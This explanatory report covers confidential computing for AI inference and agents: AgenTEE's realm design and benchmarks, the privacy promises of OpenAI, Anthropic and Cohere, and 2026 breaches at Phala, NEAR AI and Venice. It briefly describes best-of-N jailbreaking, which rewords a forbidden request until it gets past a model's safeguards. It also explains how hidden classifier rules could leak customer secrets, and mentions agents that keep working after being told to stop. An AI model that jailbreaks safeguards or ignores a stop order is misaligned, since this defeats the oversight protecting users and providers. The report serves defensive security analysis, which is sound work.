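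AgenTEE is designed to protect each of these companies' secrets, such as model weights, agent code and passwords, from the other companies and from the device's operating system. It assumes that users trust their own devices, and users type their requests into an ordinary app outside the realms. The design leaves open whether the agent's maker can see the user's data.

That question is hard for a user to answer because of how a realm starts. The device loads a public image into the realm, and Arm's firmware measures it. The realm then connects to its owner over TLS and presents an attestation. The owner sends the secret parts, which can include the agent's code, only after checking the attestation. Since the measurement covers only the public image, the user can't learn from it what the secret code does. The realm also has an encrypted connection to the agent's maker, and Abdollahi and colleagues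 describe no policy check like Omega's to keep the user's data from leaving through that connection.

### Memory that two realms share

The agent realm and the model realm have to exchange every prompt and answer. Confidential VMs normally share memory only with the hypervisor, so two of them have to encrypt each message, put it in memory the host can see and decrypt it on the other side. AgenTEE avoids this with a mechanism from *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) that lets two realms share memory while keeping out the hypervisor and all other realms. The mechanism adds 1,825 lines to Arm's firmware, an increase of about 6%.

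The two realms first need a reliable way to identify each other. The firmware gives each new realm a fresh identifier and includes it in the realm's attestation. The agent's maker checks the model realm's attestation and passes that realm's identifier to the agent realm. The model's maker does the same with the agent realm's attestation and identifier. A hypervisor that replaced the model realm with a malicious one couldn't reuse the old identifier.

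One realm then sets aside a region of its memory and tells the firmware which other realm may use it, and whether that realm may write there or only read. The second realm reserves a region of the same size and names the first realm. The firmware connects the two regions only if each realm has named the other, and the first realm can end the sharing at any time.

In tests, this took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting the messages, and it was as fast as sharing unencrypted memory with the host. The method wouldn't work on AMD's SEV-SNP, because the hardware allows only one owner per page of memory. Intel's TDX could probably support it with firmware changes. Omega can share memory among its agents because they all belong to one confidential VM.

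### Five percent on a $250 board

No commercial hardware supported CCA when AgenTEE appeared in April 2026, so Abdollahi and colleagues ran the system on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small computer board with an older Arm processor, using software called OpenCCA. According to *OpenCCA* (Bertschi and Shinde, 2025), the software imitates CCA's operations on a $250 board to estimate their speed. It replaces missing processor instructions with stand-ins and runs the realms in the ordinary part of the processor. It doesn't try to provide CCA's security, so the experiment estimates AgenTEE's speed but doesn't test its protection.

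Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE on a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, and took the median of nine queries. They compared it with running the agent and the model as two ordinary programs or in two ordinary VMs.

| Agent and model | Ordinary programs | Ordinary VMs | AgenTEE | Overhead compared with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 seconds | 96.3 seconds | 98.3 seconds | 5.1% |
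| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 seconds | 284.9 seconds | 289.6 seconds | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 seconds | 169.0 seconds | 170.8 seconds | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 seconds | 473.3 seconds | 485.2 seconds | 4.9% |

The paper gives 4.08% for the last row, which doesn't match its own times, but its headline figure of less than 5.15% still holds.

A query took between one and a half and eight minutes because the board's main processor did all the computation. Fixed delays are a very small part of such long runs. A planned extension of CCA would let realms use a graphics or AI chip, which would shorten the computation and could make the same delays a larger part of the total. Abdollahi and colleagues timed only the exchange between agent and model. An agent that books a trip would call several applications in other realms, and the 5% doesn't include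 those calls.

### What carries over from single model calls

Most of the evidence for confidential AI comes from systems like the Stanford program, where a user sends a prompt and gets an answer. Forough and colleagues rated seven systems on how well they protect each part of an agent. Three of them (TEESlice, CMIF and TEECHAT) handle only single model calls. The table shows the best rating among those three, alongside the ratings for Omega and CAEC.

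| Protection | Best single-call system | Omega | CAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and documents stay secret | Direct | Direct | None |
| Model weights stay secret | Direct | Direct | None |
| The expected code runs | Direct | Direct | None |
| Memory stays secret | Partial | Partial | Direct |
| Nobody alters tool calls | None | Direct | None |
| Messages come from the stated sender | None | Direct | Partial |
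| Users can trace where a result came from | None | Partial | Partial |
| Nobody replays old data or attestations | None | Partial | Partial |
| Side channels don't leak data | Partial | Partial | None |

The first three rows apply well to agents, because an agent's call to a model is technically the same as a chat user's. The speed results apply less fully, because Forough and colleagues found no thorough measurements of many agents sharing GPUs or of models above 405 billion parameters.

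Some shortcuts that make single calls faster are dangerous. Several designs keep only the sensitive parts of a model in an enclave and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. A common way to speed up these designs is to reuse precomputed secret values. The survey cites a 2026 attack on this shortcut that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes.

The single-call results help least with memory. A chat server can delete everything after each answer, as WhatsApp's does, but an agent has to keep documents and notes for months and search them. Forough and colleagues report that no deployed confidential computing system protects *vector stores*, the databases in which agents look up passages by meaning. Omega's AgentStore saves and restores an agent's notes, which is simpler than searching a large collection for several users with different access rights.

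CAEC's top rating for memory seems generous, because CAEC protects memory shared between running realms, not what an agent stores on disk. Kogias and Haddadi, two of the survey's three authors, also worked on CAEC. Omega's ratings call for caution too, because they describe a design whose privilege levels the tested prototype lacked.

Omega and AgenTEE both hide prompts from the model's maker by running the model inside the protected system. This requires the maker to supply the weights, and both papers test only models that anyone can download. If the compliance department wanted a closed model offered only over the internet, the analyst agent would have to send each prompt, including the employee data in it, out of Omega's confidential VM.

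## What the model provider still sees: OpenAI's Private Inference and its alternatives

If the law firm wants a closed model that its maker offers only over the internet, the merger contract has to go to the maker's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian model maker Cohere all offer or plan privacy options for such customers. The options sound alike, but they rest on three different promises:

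- *No retention* means that the provider doesn't store prompts and responses once it has processed a request.
- *No human review* means that the provider's staff don't read them, although its software may.
- *No technical access* means that neither the staff nor the provider's ordinary systems can get at the plaintext, because it exists only inside an enclave whose code the customer can check.

A provider can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. For example, a provider that deletes every prompt after two seconds could still copy it before then, and one that lets no employee read prompts may still store them for a month.

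Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store customers' data, which protects it from courts and future hackers as well as from curious staff. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had none of their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that the suit has forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats. But customers can't confirm that a provider has deleted anything. If they buy access through a reseller, they also depend on the reseller's promise, and the next section describes some resellers that broke theirs.

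### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved businesses that build its models into their own software. Its safety systems still check these customers' requests, but only one at a time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed an addition, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests.

To compare today's request with last week's, the software needs last week's text, so someone has to store it. Under zero retention, the customer stores it on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both cases, automated systems scan the text, and the customer receives much more information from an alert than OpenAI does.

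| Information | What the customer gets | What OpenAI's staff get |
|---|---|---|
| Category of the suspected activity | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | Yes | Yes |
| The rest of the alert | Yes | No |
| The prompts and responses behind it | Has them already | Only if the customer shares them |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Has them already | Yes, for manual review |

The last row is an exception that applies even under zero retention, because US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

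OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees can appeal and send OpenAI the relevant text. A law firm that OpenAI wrongly suspected of planning a cyberattack might have to choose between losing the service and showing OpenAI privileged documents.

Private Safety Processing adds a promise of no human review. The company's systems can still see the text, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, because the scanning software has to decrypt it to read it. Customer-controlled keys don't change this. The key typically stays in a key-management service, and the customer allows the provider's software to request decryption. The customer can log each request, and the software can get plaintext until the customer withdraws permission, which they can do at any time.

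Whether an OpenAI engineer could also get it depends on where the software runs and who can change it. The announcement doesn't explain either. OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper and start the rollout in September. Some customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, were already testing the system, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

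### Private Inference, in alpha since November

Private Safety Processing governs what happens to the text after a request, but the model's servers still hold the contract in plaintext during the request. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which is supposed to protect the contract during the request. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI sells Private Safety Processing and Private Inference as parts of one package, Private Intelligence, which it introduced in September.

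The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) that OpenAI's product page describes Private Inference as a combination of confidential computing and strict, verifiable controls that isolates customer data while the model runs. Faisal adds that the processing takes place in "attested confidential environments". If so, OpenAI is promising no technical access, and customers should be able to obtain a hardware-signed measurement of the code that receives their prompts.

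The law firm would also need a list of approved measurements and an independent review of the code behind them. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that when the test began, OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost. Whether the protection works could depend on the technical details, as the unmeasured settings in WhatsApp's enclaves showed.

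OpenAI's models compute on plaintext like any others, so Faisal's headline that they can work on data "without seeing it" is wrong. The enclave is supposed to keep the company from seeing the data.

The published descriptions of Private Inference mention prompts and responses but not an agent's tools, files or memory, so a customer can't assume that those are covered. How much this matters depends on which parts of the agent the provider runs.

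| Part of the agent's work | Would an enclave around the model protect it? |
|---|---|
| The contract and tool results, when the firm's client puts them in a prompt | Yes, while the model processes them |
| Queries from the firm's client to the deal register | No, they travel over a separate connection |
| Web searches or programs that the provider runs for the agent | Only if the provider puts those services in enclaves too |
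| Files in the provider's storage | Only if nothing outside an enclave can get the key |
| Notes that the provider keeps between tasks | As for files, and keeping notes also requires an exception to zero retention |
| Notes that the firm keeps itself | Only once the client puts them in a prompt |

Private Inference would protect a firm most if the firm ran its own model client, because nearly everything OpenAI receives would arrive as a prompt. It would protect the firm much less if OpenAI ran the whole agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. An enclave around the model would not protect the data on that computer or in those apps.

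### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its replacement

In June 2026, Anthropic took the opposite position on retention, and customers of its new model, Claude Fable 5, had none of the three promises. Businesses using the model had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days, even if their contracts promised zero retention. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Anthropic could also keep content it had flagged for up to two years, and reviewers it approved could read this content through a logged process.

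In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the new requirement (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*), and they did. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites September reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

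In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement. The new system still logs conversations for safety monitoring, but the customer can keep the log in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic planned to phase the system in during the fall. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

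The design fits the law firm's obligations well. Customers had told Anthropic that only their own employees could review flagged conversations, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal material and other confidential information. But a customer has to choose each protection separately. A firm that moved its log without also selecting fully automated review would have a promise that its data wouldn't be retained, but no promise that people wouldn't review it.

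It is unclear how long customers must keep the log. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says customers can follow their own retention policies, while DeepLearning.AI's article says the 30-day minimum remains. The announcement gives no number. Some minimum seems likely, since software can't find a pattern that develops over three weeks if the customer deletes the log every night.

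It's also unclear where the monitoring software runs. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described it as "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean it runs in the customer's account. But the announcement warns that customers' cloud providers may charge for data leaving the account, so some of the log may go to Anthropic for analysis.

Anthropic's model servers still process each prompt in plaintext, wherever the monitoring happens. Its safeguards control who stores and reviews the data, so they don't fit 凤凰网科技's account, in which OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving from promising not to look at customers' data toward systems in which they can't. That account may prove true of OpenAI's Private Inference.

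### Anthropic's earlier design for confidential inference

More than a year earlier, Anthropic had considered a promise of no technical access. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the white paper cited earlier, by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, gives design principles for running a model inside an enclave. Anthropic's announcement of its new safeguards, however, doesn't mention enclaves.

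The paper treats protecting customers' data and protecting the model's weights as independent goals, so a provider could truthfully advertise confidential inference that protects only the weights. The paper requires that the model's owner be able to confirm which program receives the weights and audit where they go, but it makes the same ability optional for customers and their data. It acknowledges that without this ability, customers have to trust the model's owner.

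In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic follow a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing to protect the weights of models with dangerous capabilities from theft. The key to the weights should be generated inside the enclave and stay there. The enclave should resist physical attacks and run only code that somebody has audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might keep the weights of such a model in enclaves from the start of training, so that its own staff never have direct access to them.

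Prompts and weights also have to reach the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. The paper describes three routes:

| Route | What handles plaintext |
|---|---|
| The accelerator holds its own key and decrypts everything itself | Only the accelerator |
| An enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, then encrypts it again for the accelerator | Both |
| An enclave on the main processor takes control of an accelerator that has no confidential mode | Both |

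The NVIDIA systems described so far use the second route. The first route would remove the main processor from the trusted computing base, because the processor's software would only pass along ciphertext. The third route would let a provider use chips that lack built-in protection.

On the second and third routes, a program must decrypt the weights and load them onto the accelerator. A provider can reduce the risk by using a small trusted loader for this, because a reviewer can realistically read a few thousand lines of code but not a complete serving system. If the loader starts only programs with an approved signature, engineers can update the serving software without changing the loader. The loader protects the weights better than it protects the merger contract, because the serving software still reads every prompt. A customer who checks only the loader's measurement therefore has to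 trust whoever signs the serving software.

Cloud operators also keep some control over services that run in enclaves. The paper warns that administrators can usually shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service even if they can't log in to it, and recommends limiting these powers too. Outsiders can rarely check such limits, although a third party has verified Amazon's.

### Cohere's Model Vault

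Cohere has gone furthest in selling a product that gives the provider no technical access to customers' data. Its Model Vault gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. On September 16, 2026, Cohere added an encrypted version at no extra charge. Kerner reports that it combines a confidential VM, on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the confidential VM, and the answer is sent back encrypted for the customer.

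No other customer's programs run in the law firm's separate deployment, so leaks between customers through leftover GPU memory are much less likely. But an attacker who wants the firm's data also knows where to look, because everything in the firm's Model Vault belongs to the firm. WhatsApp, by contrast, spreads its users over a pool of machines and tries to hide whose request goes where.

Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks them when the confidential VM starts. Intel can confirm that the machine runs the software Cohere registered, but that software could still copy prompts. Cohere plans to publish the source code of the whole serving system so that outsiders can check for this, though the model weights could remain secret. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's description of the code.

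Cohere told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens for each request or only at startup. A report that arrives with the response can't protect the prompt, which has already been sent. The firm's client software should therefore check an attestation on each new connection before it sends the contract, as in the Stanford protocol.

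The offers compare as follows:

| Offer | No retention | No human review | No technical access | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Yes, except flagged images | Yes, with the same exception | No | Available to approved businesses |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Yes, if the customer stores the text | Yes, with the same exception | No evidence yet | Rollout planned from September |
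| OpenAI, Private Inference | Comes from zero retention, the other half of the package | Comes from zero retention | Promised for prompts and responses | Alpha test with a few customers |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | No | Not for flagged content | No | Waived for eligible customers |
| Anthropic, new safeguards | Yes, if the customer stores the log | Yes, if the customer selects it | No | Phased rollout planned for the fall |
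| Cohere, encrypted Model Vault | Not yet open to outside checks | Promised | Promised, with attestation | Available |

### Why providers want to compare conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some attacks can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher, but together they may indicate an attack.

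Another case is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request until one version gets past the model's safeguards. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A filter that judges each request separately will stop almost all of an attacker's attempts, but the attacker will still succeed. Anthropic also wants to catch people who use a customer's stolen credentials, and OpenAI wants to detect agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop.

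The provider could detect some of these cases without keeping text. It could count refusals for each account to detect 300 refused requests in an afternoon. A sudden change in an account's location or volume might reveal a stolen password. Houze's example is harder because the software has to determine what both conversations were about.

Customers have good reasons to object to retention anyway. A hacker could steal a stored copy, or a court could order the provider to hand it over, and a law firm may not be allowed to let a provider's employee read a client's contract. Customers also don't know what would trigger a review, because neither company has disclosed its criteria for a cyberattack or for unsafe use, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. A law firm defending an accused hacker, or a bank testing its own systems, could easily produce conversations that look suspicious while doing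 legitimate work.

### A classifier inside an enclave

In principle, an enclave could let software compare conversations without letting the provider read them, and the parts needed to do this already exist. The law firm would encrypt its stored conversations, and a key broker would release the key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) inside the enclave would read the recent conversations together. It would send the firm a full alert and the provider only a category and a severity, then delete the plaintext.

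Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for this general approach in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali writes that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement that Private Safety Processing works this way.

This design would meet the firm's demand that nobody at the provider read the contract, as long as the alerts reveal little. With ten possible alert categories and four severity levels, each review has 41 possible outcomes, including no alert, so it gives the provider at most log2(41), or about 5.4 bits, of information. That is less than two letters of text, but the provider also learns which customer the alert concerns and when it occurred. An alert for serious cyber activity at a law firm might reveal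 that the firm had taken on a hacking case.

The bigger danger is that whoever writes the classifier chooses what the alerts mean. A dishonest engineer could add a rule that raises a harmless-looking alert whenever a conversation mentions a company in the first half of a list, then add more rules that each halve the remaining names. Twelve such rules could identify a merger target from a list of 4,096 companies (2^12).

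To prevent this, the enclave's measurement has to cover the classifier and its rules, and someone outside the company has to read them. A public log of measurements, like WhatsApp's, would make it risky for the provider to give one customer a special version. But the provider can't simply publish the rules, because attackers would use them to practice avoiding detection. An independent auditor could read them in confidence, but would have to review updates quickly because attack methods change. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem, along with appeals and incident handling.

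Appeals are difficult because most alerts may be false. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and the classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alerts, so only about 8% of all alerts would be correct. A reviewer who could read the conversations would dismiss most of the false alerts, but a provider that sees only a category and severity has to ask the customer or act on weak evidence.

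Asking the customer works if the customer is the victim, as with a stolen password or a dishonest employee. Anthropic's new safeguards suit these cases because they send the flags to the customer's own staff. They do little if the customer is planning the attack, and the announcement doesn't say what Anthropic would learn in that case. OpenAI always receives the category and severity, so it could at least close the account, but it would have to act without seeing the evidence.

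An attacker might also spread the work over accounts at several companies. To detect that, one classifier would have to compare different customers' conversations, so its enclave would need all their keys. A flaw in that enclave could then expose the law firm's contract along with the other customers' conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether its system would compare conversations across customers.

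## When private inference services were breached: November 2026

Customers can rarely test a provider's promise of zero data retention. From July to November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos tested some of these promises by planting fake secrets in about two million prompts and watching for anyone who used one. They detected attackers inside at least three providers, one of which was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Also in November, an intruder ran code inside an enclave at NEAR AI, a similar service, and a researcher reported a flaw in the encryption of Venice, another private inference service.

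### Bait in the prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) calls the planted secrets *canary tokens*. Each prompt had its own web address and login credentials. The credentials included working keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

The law firm could run the same test on a small scale. It could invent a password for the deal register, put it in a single prompt and send that prompt to one provider. If somebody later tries the password, that person has seen the prompt or a copy of it, so the leak must have happened at the provider or at another company on the prompt's route. If it used a different password in every prompt, the firm could also work out when the copying began and whether requests marked for zero retention were safer than the rest.

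The method finds only some of the leaks, because a thief who reads a prompt and ignores the bait leaves no trace. A login with a planted key is stronger evidence of a leak than a visit to a planted web address. Someone who uses the key has clearly taken it from a prompt and wants whatever it opens, whereas an automatic security scanner may have opened the link without any person reading the prompt.

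Thieves used the keys they stole at all three breached providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, Dragos had sent the provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole all of them. In some cases, the attacker began testing the keys, looking for stored files and more passwords, and trying to create new users to keep access within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the attacker almost certainly copied those too.

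Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran. The attacker must therefore have been copying traffic close to where it arrived. An enclave that held only the model wouldn't have protected these keys, because the requests never reached it.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were sent with the zero-retention setting, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, even if the provider stores none of them.

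### Leaks without a break-in

Other prompts leaked through companies that had legitimate access to them. On one marketplace, which gives each request to the seller with the lowest price, sellers could turn on logging and keep the prompts they received. The sellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The same person tried a key that Dragos had sent to a different gateway and never to the marketplace. That gateway was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

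Dragos also tested the models of a Chinese AI lab that it doesn't name. The lab's systems opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts. They did so for about two-thirds of requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, so the settings evidently gave no protection. Using an American company that resold the lab's models didn't help either, because prompts sent that way reached the same software.

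On November 24, MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, responded to OpenRouter's findings with an innocent explanation for such visits. anoni.net reports that MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that outsiders had received anything else from the prompts or responses. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any password or key they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

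An automatic scanner can't explain everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted the address planted in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had by then disclosed only the first eight characters of the address, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

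### OpenRouter removes three providers

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes its customers' requests on to many outside providers. It announced its response on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers, notified every customer who might be affected, and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from the rest as a precaution.

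OpenRouter wrote that the research showed no breach of its systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and it is checking network routes for providers that forward requests to someone else. Endpoints that lost their status must pass validation to regain it. Until now, OpenRouter had been routing zero-retention requests to some providers whose policies it could no longer vouch for, given the new evidence.

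By December 1, OpenRouter still hadn't named the three companies it had removed. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, based on a post on X. These may not be the three that attackers broke into, because Dragos hasn't named those, and OpenRouter could have removed a provider for ignoring privacy settings instead.

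Andrew Miller, a volunteer who audits enclave services, notes with some discomfort that such services are overrepresented among the three removed companies. Together the three handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of them, Phala, sold only enclave-based inference. One company out of three is too small a sample to show that enclave services are breached more often.

### Phala: a production server in developer mode

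Phala uses its enclaves to back up its promise of zero retention, since customers can check the attestation against its open-source code.

Miller writes that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft that Dragos uncovered. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which is meant for testing software without its normal protections. The attacker also had to break into systems outside the enclave. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller says the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard.

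The basic assumption that a company selling enclave protection would have it switched on for paying customers proved false. The attacker wanted prompts, and many of them passed through Phala. In the month up to November 11, OpenRouter sent it about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic. OpenRouter sent none after that date, which was eight days before Dragos published anything.

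The breaches followed earlier warnings. On May 5, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that checks the attestations of enclave services every day, found that all the Phala models offered through a gateway called RedPill ran on a developer version of the operating system. This version accepted remote logins, and a startup script installed a login key that the operator supplied. Phala's staff could therefore have logged in to machines that were meant to keep them out.

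The measurement included that script, so the attestation was accurate, and anyone able to interpret it could have found the open login. The registry warned that no client-side check could fix the problem, and that Phala had to switch to the production version, which disables logins. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had separately reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. The developer system seen in May may not be the fault that attackers used in November, but the repair is similar in that Phala has to run production settings and clients have to reject anything else.

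Phala had also been breached at the end of May. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface customers use to manage their confidential VMs. An attacker used the flaw to add a startup script to other people's machines, and the script may have read passwords and other settings after the machines decrypted them.

According to a timeline Phala later published, the attacker spent about seven hours building tools and testing them on their own machines, then made the first change to a customer's machine at 22:26 on May 31. After that, they worked slowly to avoid notice. At 14:47 the next day, a customer reported something odd. Phala fixed the flaw within an hour, and minutes later it had stopped the affected machines and undone the changes. It told customers to replace the machines and any secrets stored on them, and acknowledged that its own monitoring hadn't detected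 the attack.

If the measurement on these machines also included startup scripts, the machines' attestations changed that night. Only someone who compared the new values with the expected ones would have noticed the change.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

An intruder got inside NEAR AI's enclave between November 6 and 8, even though the enclave was switched on. The company published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) on November 9.

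The model server in NEAR AI's enclaves is SGLang, an open-source program. It has administrative functions that are meant to require a password, and a caller could use one of them to run their own code. According to Miller, NEAR AI had never set the password, so the only barrier between outsiders and those functions was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that decrypts incoming requests and passes them to SGLang. A bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

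NEAR AI's customers had relied on the serving software being safe as well as genuine. An intruder who can run code inside the enclave can read the prompts there without changing the measurement. The law firm could have checked NEAR AI's attestation correctly on November 8, found the expected measurement, and still sent the merger contract to a machine that an intruder controlled.

NEAR AI's investigation found the following.

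| Data | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Requests on one model server on November 8, including confidential ones | The intruder could have observed them |
| Account details of about 100 users | The intruder downloaded names and email addresses, and for some accounts the plan and balance |
| 18 agents on an older system | The intruder obtained chat histories, settings and logs |
| Access keys of two cloud customers | The keys were visible in logs, and NEAR AI has revoked them |
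| Stored conversations and files in NEAR AI's chat product | NEAR AI found no sign of access |

The 18 agents didn't run in enclaves. The intruder reached them and the account details by moving from the model server into NEAR AI's ordinary systems. An enclave does little to protect the host's other machines once someone has taken over the software inside it. Breaching an agent also does more damage than exposing a single question, because the agent's history holds everything it has worked on.

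NEAR AI closed all active sessions, replaced its credentials and the agents' tokens, took the chat product offline and installed a fix on every model server. It also reported the vulnerability to the SGLang project. The company acknowledges that confidential computing doesn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the enclave, and says it will now examine that software as rigorously as the enclave itself.

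In its report, however, NEAR AI blames SGLang and doesn't mention the missing password or the bug in the proxy. According to Miller, either a password or a sound proxy would have stopped this attack, and NEAR AI was responsible for both.

### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice is a gateway that resells models running on NEAR AI's and Phala's machines. It offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents Venice from reading a prompt on its way to the enclave. In November, KTibow, a researcher who traces which companies serve the models that others resell, reported that Venice could read the answers.

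The user's program encrypts the prompt with the enclave's key. It also sends a key of its own, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. In Venice's format, this second key is sent in a header outside the encrypted part of the request. Miller cites Venice's documentation to show that Venice's server rewrites this header on every request. A Venice employee, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers.

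The format's designers had apparently assumed that encrypting the prompt to a genuine enclave was enough to protect the whole conversation. Attestation lets the user verify whose key encrypts the prompt, but the enclave had no way to verify whose key it was using to encrypt the answer. The Stanford protocol avoids this problem because a single exchange produces the key for both directions. If the host changed the client's public value in transit, the enclave couldn't decrypt the contract.

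An answer can be as sensitive as the prompt. If the lawyer asks whether the exclusivity clause conflicts with an earlier agreement, a useful reply will quote the clause and name Ellery. In a post on November 25, KTibow argued that Venice or Phala could also obtain the rest of the conversation by making the model repeat it in an answer.

KTibow reported a weakness rather than a theft, so this case differs from the other two. The weakness undermines Venice's claim that it can't keep conversations, because Venice could read the answers if it chose to. NEAR AI designed the format, and Phala already treats it as a legacy option. A safer design would put the key used to encrypt the answer inside the encrypted request, where the gateway can't alter it.

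### What the volunteers saw

All three companies rely on open code and public attestations, which let outsiders look for faults. Most of the people who do so are volunteers. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software these services share, and of no bug bounty that covers any of the services.

That audit covered parts of dstack, the open-source system that both Phala's and NEAR AI's services run on. Two zkSecurity consultants worked on it from May 26 to June 13, 2025, for at most six engineer-weeks. They reviewed only dstack's own libraries and tools, not SGLang or NEAR AI's later configuration. The audit WhatsApp commissioned from Trail of Bits, which found 28 issues, took twice as long and covered one company's complete system.

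The volunteers nearly found the flaws at NEAR AI. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It didn't realize that one of the functions could run code, and it missed the bug in the proxy. Teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door and missed both" steps of the attack.

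That seems too hard on teemoon. An administrative function without a password is a fault whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it, and NEAR AI could have set one at any time in the two months before the break-in. The same is true of Phala's developer systems. In both cases outsiders had published a warning that justified a repair, but volunteers couldn't make the repair themselves.

Volunteers had reviewed the relevant Venice code four times since March without noticing the exposed key. Miller did one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar did two. Bednar knew the format well because he had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice.

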